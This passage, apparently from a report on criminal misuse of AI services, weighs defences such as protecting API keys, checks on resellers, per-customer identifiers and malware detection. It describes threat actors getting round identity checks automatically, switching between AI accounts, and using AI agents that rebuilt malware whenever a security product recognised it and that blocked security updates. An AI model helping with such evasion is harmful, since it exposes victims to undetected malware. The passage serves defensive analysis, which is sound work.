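Protecting keys should help, because a stolen key gives a criminal free computing and cover. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a request for code is malicious. Anthropic advises customers to treat AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their live systems and to buy access only through authorised channels. Customers can limit what each key may spend and look for use they don't recognise. AI companies can search public code for exposed keys and cancel them before a thief finds them.

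A rule that accepts requests only from the company's own servers would stop a thief who had found the key in public code. It would help less against an intruder already inside the company's systems, as in the ShinyHunters cases, and perhaps wouldn't stop one who controlled one of those servers. Okta says that stolen keys and tokens make abuse harder, but not impossible, to detect. The three weeks and the month in Anthropic's cases suggest that detection can still be slow, although Anthropic hasn't published when it first noticed either campaign.

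Anthropic checks suspected resellers for irregular activity, can then require them to verify their identity, and bans accounts that fail. This should work against careless resellers, and it doesn't affect most customers. But GTG-50020 had an automated system that got past identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces, and Google reports that threat actors now register AI accounts automatically and use software to switch between them. A reseller that can replace accounts this easily may simply keep operating after failed checks.

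Legitimate resellers are easier to deal with because they can attach an identifier for each customer to requests, as companies that build on OpenAI's API already can. A service could make this a condition of access for large resellers. Resellers that hide their customers would ignore the condition, but requests without identifiers would then stand out more.

Detecting malware on victims' computers, as antivirus software does, is the only one of these measures that works whether the code was written with Claude, with a local model or by hand. Google's Play Protect, which is on by default on Android phones with Google's services, blocks known versions of PROMPTSPY even if the malware's operators move to another AI company.

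AI is making this detection harder. Google found that LONGSTREAM, a program used against Ukrainian organisations, contained a lot of harmless code, probably written by a model to disguise the program's purpose. One sign was that it checked the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. This disguise was clumsy enough to help analysts, but better models should produce more convincing ones. GTG-20006's agents already rebuilt its malware whenever a security product recognised it, and some of its programs were designed to stop the victim's computer from receiving security updates. If they succeeded, a new detection rule based on evidence from an AI company would reach that computer too late or not at all.
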